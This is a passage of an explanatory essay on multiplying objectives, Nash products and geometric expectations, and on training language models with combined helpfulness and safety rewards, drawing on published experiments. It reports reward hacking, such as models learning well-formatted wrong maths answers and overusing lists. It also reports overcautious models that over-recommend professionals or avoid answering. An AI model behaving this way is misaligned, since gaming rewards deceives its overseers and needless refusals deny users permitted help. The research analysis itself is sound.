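| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 2.34 | 15.24 | 104.30 | 63.45 |
| Phi-4 14B | 1.42 | 3.84 | 23.27 | 167.59 | 166.76 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.79 | 2.96 | 18.89 | 124.50 | 47.52 |

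With ten texts, the method took 16 to 24 times as long as the base model, or 60 to 117 times as long when it worked in bytes. More efficient batching could reduce this time. In these experiments, the quality of the approximation levelled off at about 10 to 25 texts, but the tasks were short and both prompts were for the same task. With a safety expert that favours very different texts from the base model, the method might need many more.

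Uneven weights can be a sign that the number of texts is too small. In tests on mathematics problems, *Cache Coherent Resampling for Efficient Test Time Scaling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that failures were much more likely when a few texts held nearly all the weight. But this sign can miss a problem, because ten texts that share the same bad beginning can have perfectly even weights. There is also no established way to choose the number in advance. Golowich, Chen and colleagues write in *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026) that such methods have lacked a principled account of how much each additional computation improves accuracy, and they begin to develop one.

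## What does a veto mean when objectives are multiplied?

In a probability model, zero always means that the outcome cannot happen. Multiplication can also combine scores for how well an option meets objectives such as helpfulness and safety, but these scores have no natural zero. A safety scale from 0 to 10 and one from −5 to 5 can rank every option in the same order, but multiplying each by a helpfulness score can lead to different choices, because the two scales put the zero, and so the veto, in different places.

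### The Nash product

The usual remedy is to measure each score from a baseline. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two rational people should agree on when they can help each other in several ways. He described each person's preferences with a utility function, which gives better options higher numbers. Multiplying these numbers by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves the preferences unchanged. Nash left the scale arbitrary but set both people's utilities to zero if they don't cooperate, a baseline economists now call the disagreement point. He showed that, under a few assumptions, the two should choose the option with the highest product of utilities among those where both gain.

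With more parties or objectives, and with weights, the Nash product of an option x is

N(x) = (u₁(x) − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂(x) − d₂)^w₂ × … × (uₙ(x) − dₙ)^wₙ

Here uᵢ(x) is option x's score on objective i, dᵢ is that objective's baseline, and wᵢ is its weight. The formula has no normalizing constant Z because the aim is to pick the option with the highest product, not to assign probabilities to the options.

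Nash let the parties choose by lottery and assumed that they never choose an option if another is better for both, that a symmetrical situation gives both the same, and that removing options they would not have chosen doesn't change their choice. To prove that they choose the option with the highest product of utilities, he rescaled the utilities so that this option is at (1, 1). No option can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because a lottery with a small chance of that option and otherwise (1, 1) would have a product above 1. All the options therefore fit inside a symmetrical square with one side along the line where the utilities add up to 2. If every point in that square were available, the parties would choose (1, 1), because it is the only point that gives both the same and that no other point improves on for both. Removing the extra options doesn't change that choice.

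In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter nine items. The trade with the highest product of gains gives Bill 12 and Jack 5. The highest possible sum is 18, but one trade that reaches it gives Bill all 18 and Jack nothing, so its product is zero. Jack would have no reason to agree to that trade, so the veto is literal in bargaining, where a party that gains nothing can refuse the deal.

### Who sets the zero?

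Suppose a system must choose between option A, which scores 10 on helpfulness and 0.1 on safety, and option B, which scores 4 on both. The baselines are zero and the weights are equal.

| Safety scores | A | B | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 10 and 0.1 | 4 and 4 | A wins, 10.1 to 8 | B wins, 16 to 1 |
| Multiplied by 100 | 10 and 10 | 4 and 400 | B wins, 404 to 20 | B wins, 1,600 to 100 |
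| Increased by 5 | 10 and 5.1 | 4 and 9 | A wins, 15.1 to 13 | A wins, 51 to 36 |

Rescaling one objective can change which option has the highest sum, but adding a constant to it can't. The opposite holds for the product. *Scale invariance versus translation variance in Nash bargaining problem* (2011) makes the same distinction, allowing utilities to be rescaled but not shifted.

In the example, adding more than 2.5 to every safety score gives A the highest product. Whoever sets the zero point of the safety scale therefore decides what safety can veto. If they set it at A's safety score of 0.1, A's product becomes zero, however helpful A is. If they set it far below every option's score, safety hardly affects the choice.

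Adding the same large constant c to both scores makes the product behave like a sum. If h is helpfulness and s is safety,

(h + c) × (s + c) = c² + c × (h + s) + h × s

The c² term is the same for every option, and as c grows, c(h + s) outweighs h × s. When c is 10, A wins by 202 to 196.

Multiplying exponentiated rewards, which can serve as experts in a product, also ranks options by the sum of the rewards, because e^h × e^s equals e^(h + s). Adding 5 to every safety reward multiplies all the products by e⁵ and changes no ranking. A score of zero is therefore a veto only when the scores are multiplied without being exponentiated first.

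In a negotiation, the baseline is what each party gets without a deal, and it also affects the split. Two people who can divide 10 units, and who both get nothing without a deal, maximize the Nash product by taking 5 each. If one of them would get 4 units without a deal, the split becomes 7 to 3 in that person's favor.

In a negotiation, each party's baseline is what it gets by walking away. Helpfulness and safety have no such fallback, so a designer has to choose baselines for them, including when training a language model on a Nash-type reward. One option is the score for refusing to answer, but if refusing is the safest response available, no answer can score above the safety baseline, and the rule excludes them all. The designer has to set the safety baseline lower than that, which means deciding how much safety the system may give up.

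### Options below the baseline

Two losses multiply to a positive number. Suppose option C is 3 points below the helpfulness baseline and 6 below the safety baseline. Its product is (−3) × (−6) = 18, higher than B's 16, although C is worse than no deal on both objectives. Nash avoided this by considering only options with positive gains for both people, and any system that uses a Nash product has to exclude the other options before multiplying. (With fractional weights the calculation can also break down, since a negative number has no real square root.)

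This exclusion is itself a hard veto, because it rules out an option that falls slightly below one baseline, however good the option is otherwise. If an option only matches one baseline, its product is zero whatever its other gains, so gains of 1,000 and 0 tie with gains of 0 and 0. Just above the baseline, multiplication allows extreme trade-offs, since raising the safety gain from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the product as much as doubling the helpfulness gain.

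### The case for geometric maximisation

Geometric maximisation means choosing the option whose scores have the highest geometric mean, rather than the highest arithmetic mean. When the weights sum to one and the baselines are fixed, this is the same as maximising the Nash product. Garrabrant (2022) argues for it in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* by imagining someone who has to decide for a group without knowing which member they will be.

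A utilitarian in that position maximises the average of everyone's expected utility, weighting each person by the chance of being them. An egalitarian, as Garrabrant defines the term, maximises the expected utility of whoever is worst off. Both need to know how people's utility scales compare. The utilitarian also needs the weights, and the egalitarian also needs everyone's zero point. But preferences alone don't determine the scales, and Garrabrant has no independent way to set them.

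If utilities are scaled wrongly, one person can determine the decision. In Garrabrant's example, a utilitarian would give Cookie Monster nearly all the resources because he gets so much utility from each cookie. An egalitarian has the opposite problem with Oscar the Grouch, who always counts as the worst off because he gets almost no utility from anything.

Both problems appear if ten cookies are divided between Cookie Monster, whose utility scale gives him 1,000 units per cookie, and another person, whose scale gives one unit per cookie. Giving Cookie Monster all ten maximizes the sum. Giving him about a hundredth of a cookie and the other person the rest maximizes the lower of the two utilities. Giving each of them five maximizes the product, whatever the scales. If Cookie Monster had a weight of 0.9 and the other person 0.1, a split of nine to one would maximize the weighted product.

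Garrabrant proves that, for given weights and zero points, utilities can be rescaled so that the utilitarian and the egalitarian agree, and that the option they agree on is the one with the highest Nash product. Like Nash's proof, this one rescales everyone's utility to 1 at that option. In the cookie example, this means dividing Cookie Monster's utility by 5,000 and the other person's by 5. Every split of the ten cookies then has a total utility of 2, so the utilitarian finds no split better than five each, and the egalitarian chooses five each because it gives the worst-off person the most utility. The result assumes that the group may use lotteries and that everyone can gain at once.

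This is a good argument if we know the zeros better than the scales. Garrabrant thinks we do, and suggests basing the zeros on an achievable default world, but doesn't say how to find that world. This is a serious gap for a safety objective, because the veto depends on where its zero is set, and the argument takes that as given.

### Averages and actual outcomes

Most choices have uncertain results, so a rule also has to say whether it averages before or after multiplying. Garrabrant first averages each person's utility over everything that might happen and then multiplies across people. Two other rules look similar but treat rare disasters or alternating failures differently:

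- The product of expected scores, as in Garrabrant's rule, is average helpfulness times average safety.
- The expected product multiplies helpfulness by safety in each possible outcome and then averages the results.
- The geometric expectation also multiplies the two scores in each outcome, but then raises each result to the power of its probability and multiplies them all together.

The table applies these rules to five policies, with helpfulness given first and safety second.

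| Policy | Product of expected scores | Expected product | Geometric expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always (10, 10) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 99% (10, 10), 1% (10, 0) | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| 99% (10, 10), 1% (10, 0.0001) | 99 | 99 | 89 |
| 50% (10, 0), 50% (0, 10) | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Always (4, 4) | 16 | 16 | 16 |

A 1% chance of zero safety lowers the average safety score from 10 to 9.9, so the product of expected scores falls by only 1%, but the geometric expectation falls to zero. If the bad outcome has a safety score of 0.0001 instead of zero, the geometric expectation is still 89. The outcome's probability works like an expert's weight in a geometric mean, and a weight of 0.01 weakens almost any soft veto. The safety score in the bad outcome would have to be below about 10⁻²⁹ to halve the policy's value.

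The fourth policy is useful but unsafe half the time, and safe but useless the other half. The product of expected scores ranks it above a policy that always scores (4, 4), because its average score on each objective is 5. Under this rule, the veto applies only to average scores, so a policy can rank well even if every outcome is bad on one of the objectives.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by rewarding them, have names for the two orders of calculation. The scalarised expected return averages each objective's total reward and then combines the averages into one number. The expected scalarised return combines the totals in each run and then averages. Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, compare them in a small example, using the logarithm of the product as the combined score. Options that score (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9) reproduce their results. Averaging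 first favours a coin toss between the two extremes, with average scores of (5, 5) and a product of 25. Scoring each run first favours the middle option, with 16, because either extreme has a product of only 9. (Averaging logarithms gives the same ranking as the geometric expectation, as long as no score is zero.)

*An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) recommends scoring each run before averaging when people care about a single result, such as a patient weighing a cure against side effects. Averaging before scoring suits a goal that concerns many runs together. A safety veto should usually be applied to each run, because a good average doesn't help someone harmed by one bad output.

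*It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes an even finer division, which combines the rewards at each moment and adds up the results. This suits designers who want to penalise a dangerous combination whenever it occurs. A system that scores (10, 0) at one step and (0, 10) at the next has totals of 10 and 10, whose product is 100, but multiplying the scores at each step and then adding the results gives 0.

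Scoring whole runs makes planning harder, because the best next action can depend on what has already happened. If a run in the example starts 2 points ahead on the first objective, the best choice changes from (4, 4) to (1, 9), since 3 × 9 is more than 6 × 4. Kim and colleagues handle this by including the rewards earned so far in the system's description of its situation.

### Any chance of zero

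In *Geometric Averaging in Consequentialist Ethics*, Harwood defends the geometric expectation for decisions that carry a risk of ruin. Suppose a coin toss either raises a population by 50% or lowers it by 40%. The average result is a 5% increase. But one head and one tail multiply the population by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a population that faces the toss every generation almost certainly dies out. The geometric expectation is a factor of about 0.95 per toss, which correctly indicates a decline. Maximizing it also rules out gambling the Earth's population on a 51% chance of doubling it and a 49% chance of extinction, a bet that maximizing the average would favor.

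The rule then ranks a 1% chance of extinction equal to a 99% chance, because both have a geometric expectation of zero. Harwood breaks such ties by replacing zero with a tiny positive number and letting that number shrink toward zero. In the limit, the option with the lower chance of zero always wins, and the other outcomes matter only if those chances are equal.

The position of zero is a problem here too. In one of Harwood's cases, a captain has a fleet of a million people, half of them in danger. He can save 40,000 of the endangered people for certain or take a 10% chance of saving all 500,000. If his fleet holds the only people left, the geometric expectation is 540,000 survivors for the safe plan and about 536,000 for the gamble. If another million people are alive in a distant fleet, the gamble has the higher expectation, at about 1,544,000 against 1,540,000. The captain's choice depends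 on people it cannot affect. Harwood admits that this looks absurd but partly defends it, arguing that a conservationist might reasonably take different risks with a colony of parrots after learning that the species has another one.

### The independence objection

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, rests on a few axioms. One is independence: if one prospect is better than another, adding the same chance of a third prospect to both doesn't change which is better (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025, *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*).

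The product of expected scores violates this axiom. It ranks (4, 4) above (9, 1), with products of 16 and 9. If each option is replaced with a coin toss between it and (1, 9), the expected scores become (2.5, 6.5) and (5, 5). Their products are 16.25 and 25, so the ranking reverses.

The economist John Harsanyi used the axioms in 1955 to argue that a group's good must be a sum of individual utilities. Under his other main premise, Ex-Ante Pareto, a prospect that is at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is also better for someone. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the argument with two people, Ann and Bob, who both like coconuts least. We can set the utility of a coconut at zero for each of them, and the group's value at zero when both get coconuts.

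1. In the first lottery, a coin toss decides whether Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry, or both get coconuts.
2. In the second lottery, a coin toss decides whether Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut, or Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry.
3. Ann has a 50% chance of an apple in both lotteries, and Bob has a 50% chance of a strawberry. By Ex-Ante Pareto, the lotteries are equally good.
4. By expected utility theory, the value of each lottery is the average value of its two results. The value of "apple and strawberry" must therefore equal the value of "apple and coconut" plus that of "coconut and strawberry".
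5. When Bob gets a coconut either way, only Ann's utility matters, so the value of "apple and coconut" is her utility for an apple times some weight. The same holds for Bob's strawberry. The group's value is thus a weighted sum.

A multiplicative rule must violate at least one premise. The product of expected scores is consistent with step 3 but violates step 4, because it gives zero to both results of the second lottery and a positive value to the lottery itself. The expected product satisfies step 4 but not step 3, because it gives the first lottery a positive value and the second zero, since someone always ends up with a coconut in the second. The geometric expectation can also conflict with Ex-Ante Pareto. It ranks a certain (4, 4) above a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10), even though the toss gives each party 5 in expectation.

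### Fair lotteries and forbidden states

One reply to the objection is that the Nash product is a procedure for settling a disagreement, and a procedure need not resemble the preferences of a single rational person. Suppose two patients need the only dose of a medicine. Giving it to either one for certain has a Nash product of 1 × 0 = 0, while a fair coin toss gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The sum of utilities is 1 either way, yet many people think the toss is fairer. Nash allowed that a fair bargain might let chance decide who gains, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list the economist Peter Diamond (1967) among those who reject independence.

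The procedure works only if the parties stick to the result. Once the coin has favoured one patient, applying the rule again would lead to another toss, and then another. The parties can prevent this by agreeing before the toss to accept the outcome.

This reply is convincing for people, who can have a claim to a fair chance, but much weaker for objectives. A coin toss between a useful but unsafe answer and a safe but useless one treats helpfulness and safety evenly, yet produces an unsafe answer half the time.

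The other reply is to accept that some states should be avoided no matter what must be given up. This supports the geometric expectation, which mainly conflicts with a different axiom, continuity. Continuity implies that if prospect A is better than B, and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C, with a small enough chance of C, is better than B. But a geometric expectation ranks any prospect with a chance of scoring zero below a certain positive score. It can also violate independence, because adding a 1% chance of scoring zero to two unequal prospects makes them tie, though Harwood's way of breaking ties restores the original order.

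In a comment on *Should we maximize the geometric expectation of utility*, a critic objected that scores and averaging rules aren't separate choices, because someone writing scores for a robot would choose different numbers depending on how the robot would average them. The author replied that no finite scores can make an ordinary average avoid a state no matter what, whereas a zero in a geometric expectation does. The critic answered that a rule cannot also include states to achieve no matter what, since a lottery between a state of each kind would make no sense.

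Such avoidance can require large sacrifices. Harwood compares a certain loss of 99.9% of the population with a prospect in which the population can grow arbitrarily large but has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ risk of extinction. Maximizing the geometric expectation means choosing the loss. It also means accepting any loss short of extinction to reduce the risk of extinction even slightly. Since almost every real action carries some risk of the forbidden state, a system that followed this rule strictly would devote nearly all its effort to reducing that risk.

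## What happens when language models are trained on multiplied rewards?

Developers often train a chat model on several rewards at once, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and usually combine them in a weighted sum, so a high score on one objective can offset a low score on another. With equal weights, a response that scores 9 for helpfulness and −5 for harmlessness has the same total as one that scores 2 for each. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) points out two faults in this method. One critically low reward can reduce the sum about as much as several mildly low ones, and progress on an objective that is already satisfactory raises the sum as much as equal progress on one that is far from satisfactory.

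### From odds to probabilities

A reward model learns from pairs of responses that people have compared. Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response y to response y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)). Here r is the reward, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training then adjusts the language model to maximise its average reward u, minus γ times its KL divergence from the base model p₀. The best possible result is

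p(y) = p₀(y) × e^(u(y)/γ) / Z

This is a product of experts in which the exponentiated reward has a weight of 1/γ. Summing rewards therefore multiplies their exponentials, but no objective gets a reliable veto, because e^r has no upper limit and one huge factor can cancel a tiny one.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, removed this possibility by converting each reward into a probability. They call a response good on an objective if people would prefer it to a reference response, and they want the model to write as the base model would on condition that the response is good. As in guided decoding, Bayes' rule then calls for multiplying the base model's probability by the probability that the response is good. The matching reward is the logarithm of that probability. With n objectives, the logarithms add up:

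u(y) = log σ(r₁(y) − r₁(ref)) + … + log σ(rₙ(y) − rₙ(ref))

If the judgements are independent, the product of the probabilities is the chance that the response is good on every objective, so adding their logarithms acts as a logical AND.

The first two rows below are Wang and colleagues' own example, with helpfulness and harmlessness as the two objectives. The third is a more extreme case.

| Chance of being good: helpfulness, harmlessness | Product of the odds (raw sum) | Product of the probabilities (transformed sum) |
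|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9 | 9 × 9 = 81 | 0.81 |
| 0.45, 0.99 | 0.818 × 99 = 81 | 0.4455 |
| 0.9999, 0.01 | 9,999 × 0.0101 = 101 | 0.01 |

A raw reward, measured from the reference, is the logarithm of the odds that the response is good, so summing raw rewards multiplies the odds. The first two responses tie under the raw sum, while the transformed sum favours the balanced one by a factor of about 1.8. The third response is almost certainly harmful, yet it ranks highest under the raw sum. The transformed sum puts it 81 times below the first. These ratios assume that γ is 1. If γ is 0.1, the factor of 1.8 grows to about 400.

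The transformation limits how much a high score can increase the reward, but it penalizes low scores about as much as before, because log σ(z) is almost equal to z far below the reference. If a response's chance of beating the reference rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the raw reward makes it 10 times as likely relative to its rivals, while the transformed reward makes it only 1.01 times as likely.

Subtracting the reference is essential because comparisons determine only differences between rewards, so the zero point of a raw reward is arbitrary. A response that matches the reference gets a probability of 0.5, whereas in a Nash product it would get zero. A designer can therefore use a refusal as the harmlessness reference without excluding every response slightly less harmless than refusing.

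### When the judgements are not independent

Reward models give the probability that a response is good on each objective separately. To multiply these probabilities, Wang and colleagues assume that judgements on different objectives are independent for a given prompt and response. Helpful responses can still tend to be less harmless, because the assumption applies only to the uncertainty that remains about each particular response.

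Suppose an answer about drug doses has a 50% chance of being judged helpful and a 50% chance of being judged harmless. Multiplying these gives a 25% chance that it is judged both. If half the judges assume the user is a nurse and find the answer both helpful and harmless, while the rest find it neither, the true chance is 50%. If instead half read it as a harmless but useless refusal, and half as useful but dangerous advice, the true chance is zero.

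If the two chances are p and q, the chance of success on both is at most the smaller of them and at least p + q − 1. A response with a 1% chance of being harmless therefore has at most a 1% chance of being good on both objectives, whether or not the objectives are independent. The ranking of middling responses does depend on independence. The product is also too low when objectives overlap. If five reward models measure nearly the same quality and each gives 0.8, their product is 0.33, but the chance of success on all five is close to 0.8.

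### The helpful-and-harmless experiment

Wang and colleagues used a public dataset from Anthropic with about 44,000 human comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They trained a small reward model for each objective on half the data, then trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on the two rewards combined, varying γ. Their baseline was a weighted sum of the raw rewards, using the best-performing weights. They scored the results with a larger reward model that they hadn't used in training. A response counted as a win if it scored higher than the starting model's median response on both objectives.

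Models trained on the transformed rewards won more often at every distance from the starting model. The gap was widest at large distances, where training on raw rewards led to reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in its reward instead of improving. In separate tests with one objective at a time, models trained on raw rewards for helpfulness overused lists, and those trained for harmlessness told users to consult a professional too often. There is little hacking close to the starting model, so Wang and colleagues attribute the advantage there mainly to the logical AND.

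They also ran a test without further training. The starting model wrote up to 191 responses to each prompt, and they used each formula to select the best one. The transformed sum again won more often, and its selections had more balanced rewards. This is close to a comparison of a product with a sum under equal conditions, but the measure of success favoured the product. A response won only if it exceeded the starting model's median on both objectives, and that median was also the reference level.

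The baseline also added the raw rewards. Adding the two probabilities instead would have separated the gain from multiplying from the gain from capping each reward. The ablations, which remove one component at a time, covered only helpfulness. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, and applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting a reference made the results worse.

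### A concave reward without a veto

Maura-Rivero and colleagues change the shape of a reward but keep the sum. Their method takes its name from the Inada conditions, which economists use to describe goods that matter enormously when scarce and hardly at all when plentiful. In the version that worked best, a reward r becomes

log(r + 1) if r is above zero, and 2r otherwise

The transformation turns a harmlessness reward of −5 into −10 and a reward of 5 into only 1.8. Google's Gemma 2B was trained on the sum of this transformed reward and an unchanged helpfulness reward. A larger Gemma model then compared its responses with those of a model trained on the plain sum. On harmlessness, 55% of the comparisons were ties, and the new model won 75% of the rest. On helpfulness it won 52%, so it was safer than the other model without being less helpful.

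The penalty for harm is still linear, and the helpfulness reward has no cap. Ten extra points of helpfulness fully offset a harmlessness reward of −5, so harmlessness has no veto.

The method is also hard to tune. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues removed the doubled penalty but kept the logarithm, the model avoided answering so often that it won only 7% of the helpfulness comparisons, excluding ties. This is surprising, since a lighter penalty for harm should make a model less evasive.

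### Multiplying user and model welfare

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTALIGN*, multiply two scores directly. Their reward is √(U × L), where U is the user's welfare and L is the model's. "Welfare" here just means a weighted average of measurable qualities:

- User welfare is 50% answer quality, 20% suitable length and 30% short reasoning.
- Model welfare is 40% answer quality, 20% suitable length and 40% correct use of a prescribed reasoning format, in which the model estimates how different replies would benefit each side.

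Zhu and colleagues chose the product partly because it falls to zero if either side gets nothing. The harmonic mean also has this property. They trained the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the product and, for comparison, on an equally weighted sum of U and L. The table shows the answer quality they report and the average of U and L, calculated from their separate scores.

| Task | Quality, trained on sum | Quality, trained on product | Average welfare, trained on sum | Average welfare, trained on product |
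|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.419 | 0.498 | 0.459 | 0.514 |
| Writing | 0.725 | 0.762 | 0.589 | 0.609 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.910 | 0.923 | 0.708 | 0.736 |
| Safety | 0.609 | 0.980 | 0.712 | 0.723 |

Training on the product did better than training on the sum on every task, including on average welfare, which training on the sum was supposed to maximise. A model that had fully maximised the sum could not have scored lower on that measure, so at least part of the product's advantage comes from how well training went, not from a better definition of the goal. Training on the sum did better on some other measures, for example covering more of the best available trade-offs between U and L in writing and safety.

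The large gap in answer quality on the safety task probably overstates the difference in the models' behaviour. An AI judge rated 94.3% of the sum-trained model's responses on the same dataset as appropriate, compared with 97.3% of the product-trained model's. For harmful requests alone, the sum-trained model offered a safe alternative in 91.5% of its responses and the product-trained model in 98.0%. On harmful requests from a dataset not used in training, their answer quality scores were 0.322 and 0.496 respectively.

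A safety veto cannot explain these gains, because safety is only one part of answer quality, which is only part of U and L. An unsafe answer that is perfect in every other respect has a quality of 0, a U of 0.5 and an L of 0.6. Its reward is 0.548 under the product and 0.55 under the average. A perfect answer gets 1 under both. Zhu and colleagues would have had to make safety a separate factor to give it a veto.

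### Molecules that must meet every requirement

The clearest example of how a product differs from a sum comes from chemistry. *C-MORAL* (Gao, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to edit a candidate drug molecule so that its weak properties improve and its good ones stay as they are. An edit succeeds only if it meets the requirement for every property.

The reward is the geometric mean of a molecule's property scores. Each score is between 0 and 1 and comes from a sigmoid curve that is steepest around the required value. The training algorithm, GRPO, generates several molecules for each prompt and reinforces those with rewards above the group's average. The ablation used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on tasks similar to its training data.

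| Training reward | Successful edits | Similarity to the original molecule |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33.7% | 0.58 |
| Arithmetic mean | 24.2% | 0.35 |
| Geometric mean | 39.7% | 0.58 |
| Geometric mean with sigmoid scores | 48.9% | 0.59 |

Training on the arithmetic mean made the model worse because it improved the easy properties and worsened the others. Changing only the averaging rule raised success from 24.2% to 39.7%.

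Gao and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the available trade-offs. Suppose the model can reach scores of (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) or (0, 1) on two properties. If the weights add up to 1, the middle option never has the highest weighted sum, because it always scores 0.4 and one of the extremes always scores at least 0.5. But it has the highest product, 0.16, because the product for either extreme is 0.

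Differences in scale may be a simpler explanation for some of the improvement. Before the sigmoid step, the properties have very different scales, which affects a sum but not a product, as with the Nash product. The ablation doesn't include an arithmetic mean of the sigmoid scores, which would have separated the two explanations. A smooth version of the minimum, used with a related algorithm, did almost as well as the geometric mean, with 47.0% success, so the benefit may come from any rule that emphasises the weakest property.

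### Reward hacking caused by aggregation

Combining rewards can cause reward hacking even if each reward is accurate. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with equal rewards for a correct answer, the right format and a suitable length. Between training steps 35 and 40 of one run, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers. By the end, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average accuracy on three test sets had dropped from 55.9% to 37.5%.

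A fixed sum gives the same reward to a correct answer in the wrong format as to a wrong answer in the right format. Format is easier to learn, so it improves first. Correct answers then become rare among the model's attempts, so training has few of them to reinforce.

A product would have blocked this shortcut, because a wrong answer would get zero however well the model formatted it. But it would also give zero to a correct answer in the wrong format and to an answer that fails on everything. If only one response in 20 meets all three requirements, about two thirds of groups of eight contain no such response. Every response in those groups gets zero, and GRPO learns nothing from them. (A floor under the rewards would restore some of the differences.)

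When scores vary continuously, a product also lets a higher score make up for a lower one. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.4 give the same product as 0.6 and 0.6. Any fixed, continuous formula that combines two scores into one number must give some different pairs the same result. If no score can exceed 1, the product can't exceed the lowest score, which rules out the most extreme trade-offs but not moderate ones.

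Yuan and colleagues instead change the weights of the sum during training, raising them for rewards that are lagging, unstable or no longer improving. This increased average accuracy from 37.5% to 60.7% but reduced correct formatting from 94.4% to 70.2%, so their method also made a trade-off, in the opposite direction. In their ablation, multiplying the three signals that set the weights gave an accuracy of 60.7%, against 57.6% for adding them. The rewards themselves were still added, so this result provides little evidence about multiplying rewards.

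### When training makes one objective worse

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a condition for when training on a combined score makes an individual objective worse. In a small training step, an objective improves if its reward covaries positively with the combined score, meaning that responses with a higher combined score also tend to do better on that objective. If the covariance is negative, the objective gets worse. The result holds for any formula that combines the rewards, including a product.

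Suppose half of a model's responses score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, and the other half score 0.5 and 0.8. The products are 0.45 and 0.40, so training makes the first kind more common. Average safety then falls from 0.65 towards 0.5, even though safety is a factor in the reward.

The condition describes one small step and doesn't account for every decline over a whole run. In Lu and Jiang's experiments, accuracy on math problems fell from a peak of about 0.50 to 0.36 even though almost none of the covariances were negative. When they trained the same model on accuracy alone, its final accuracy was 0.535, so most of the decline came from training on several objectives together.

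They compared nine existing ways of combining objectives and one of their own, which raises an objective's weight when its covariance gets too low. On mathematics problems, one objective declined while another improved in 19 of 30 runs, and the one that declined was always accuracy. Eighteen of those runs used one of two Qwen2.5 models. On the newer Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only the plain weighted sum had this problem, so the choice of model mattered at least as much as the formula.

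Nash-MTL was the closest of the nine methods to a product. It applies Nash's bargaining solution to the parameter changes that each objective would make. On both Qwen2.5 models, it lost at least 0.10 of its peak accuracy. But because it combines parameter changes rather than multiplying each response's scores, its failure is only indirect evidence about multiplied rewards. Neither Lu and Jiang nor Yuan and colleagues trained a model on a product of rewards.

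## When is the veto too weak to provide safety?

A soft veto gives an unsafe output a low but nonzero probability, so another factor in the product can outweigh it. Even if none does, a small probability of an unsafe output remains each time the system runs. An expert also can only veto outputs that it recognises as unsafe.

### When a reward outweighs the base model

The optimum of training on a reward r with a KL penalty of weight γ is the product p(y) = p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/γ) / Z. The base model p₀ is the safeguard, because it gives strange or destructive behaviour a very low probability.

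*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) proves that maximising the penalised reward is the same as moving as close as possible to this product. For any model q, the definition of KL divergence gives

average reward of q − γ × D(q‖p₀) = γ × log Z − γ × D(q‖p)

The left side is what training maximises. On the right, only the last term depends on q, and it vanishes when q equals p.

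Suppose the base model gives a harmful kind of output a probability of one in a billion, and the reward model mistakenly scores it above everything else. The reward then multiplies its odds by e^(advantage/γ), so an advantage of γ × log(10⁹), or about 20.7 × γ, raises its probability to 50%. The Bradley–Terry model also converts any reward advantage into a predicted rate at which people would prefer the output to an alternative.

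| Penalty weight γ | Reward advantage needed | Corresponding preference rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.7 | 99.9999999% |
| 0.1 | 2.07 | 89% |
| 0.01 | 0.207 | 55% |

When the weight γ is 0.1, a reward model that wrongly predicts an 89% preference for the harmful output cancels a base probability of one in a billion. Weights this low are used in practice. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) compared several values of γ. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward that training optimised but improved the model's win rate.

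The formula describes the optimum, which real training may never reach. Training can only reinforce outputs that the model generates, and at first the model would almost never generate a one-in-a-billion output. Training can still lead to that output gradually if less extreme versions of the behaviour also earn extra reward.

Some developers weaken the base model's role on purpose. *DAPO* (2025), a method for training reasoning models, drops the penalty because such models move far from their starting point anyway. It also replaces the learned reward model with a rule that checks the final answer, which leaves fewer errors to exploit. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keep a penalty but periodically replace the reference model with a recent version of the model being trained. If each stage reached its optimum on the same reward, k stages would give p₀(y) × e^(k × r(y)/γ) / Z.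 Ten stages with γ at 1 would then weaken the original base model's veto as much as one stage with γ at 0.1.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

How much damage reward errors can do depends on how common extreme errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) as t grows. Financial returns are a standard example, while a bell curve is light-tailed.

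Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some model has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. Their proof raises the total probability of outputs with rewards above t to c/t, which raises the average reward by at least about c. If T(t) was the original probability of those outputs, the divergence is about

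(c/t) × log((c/t) / T(t))

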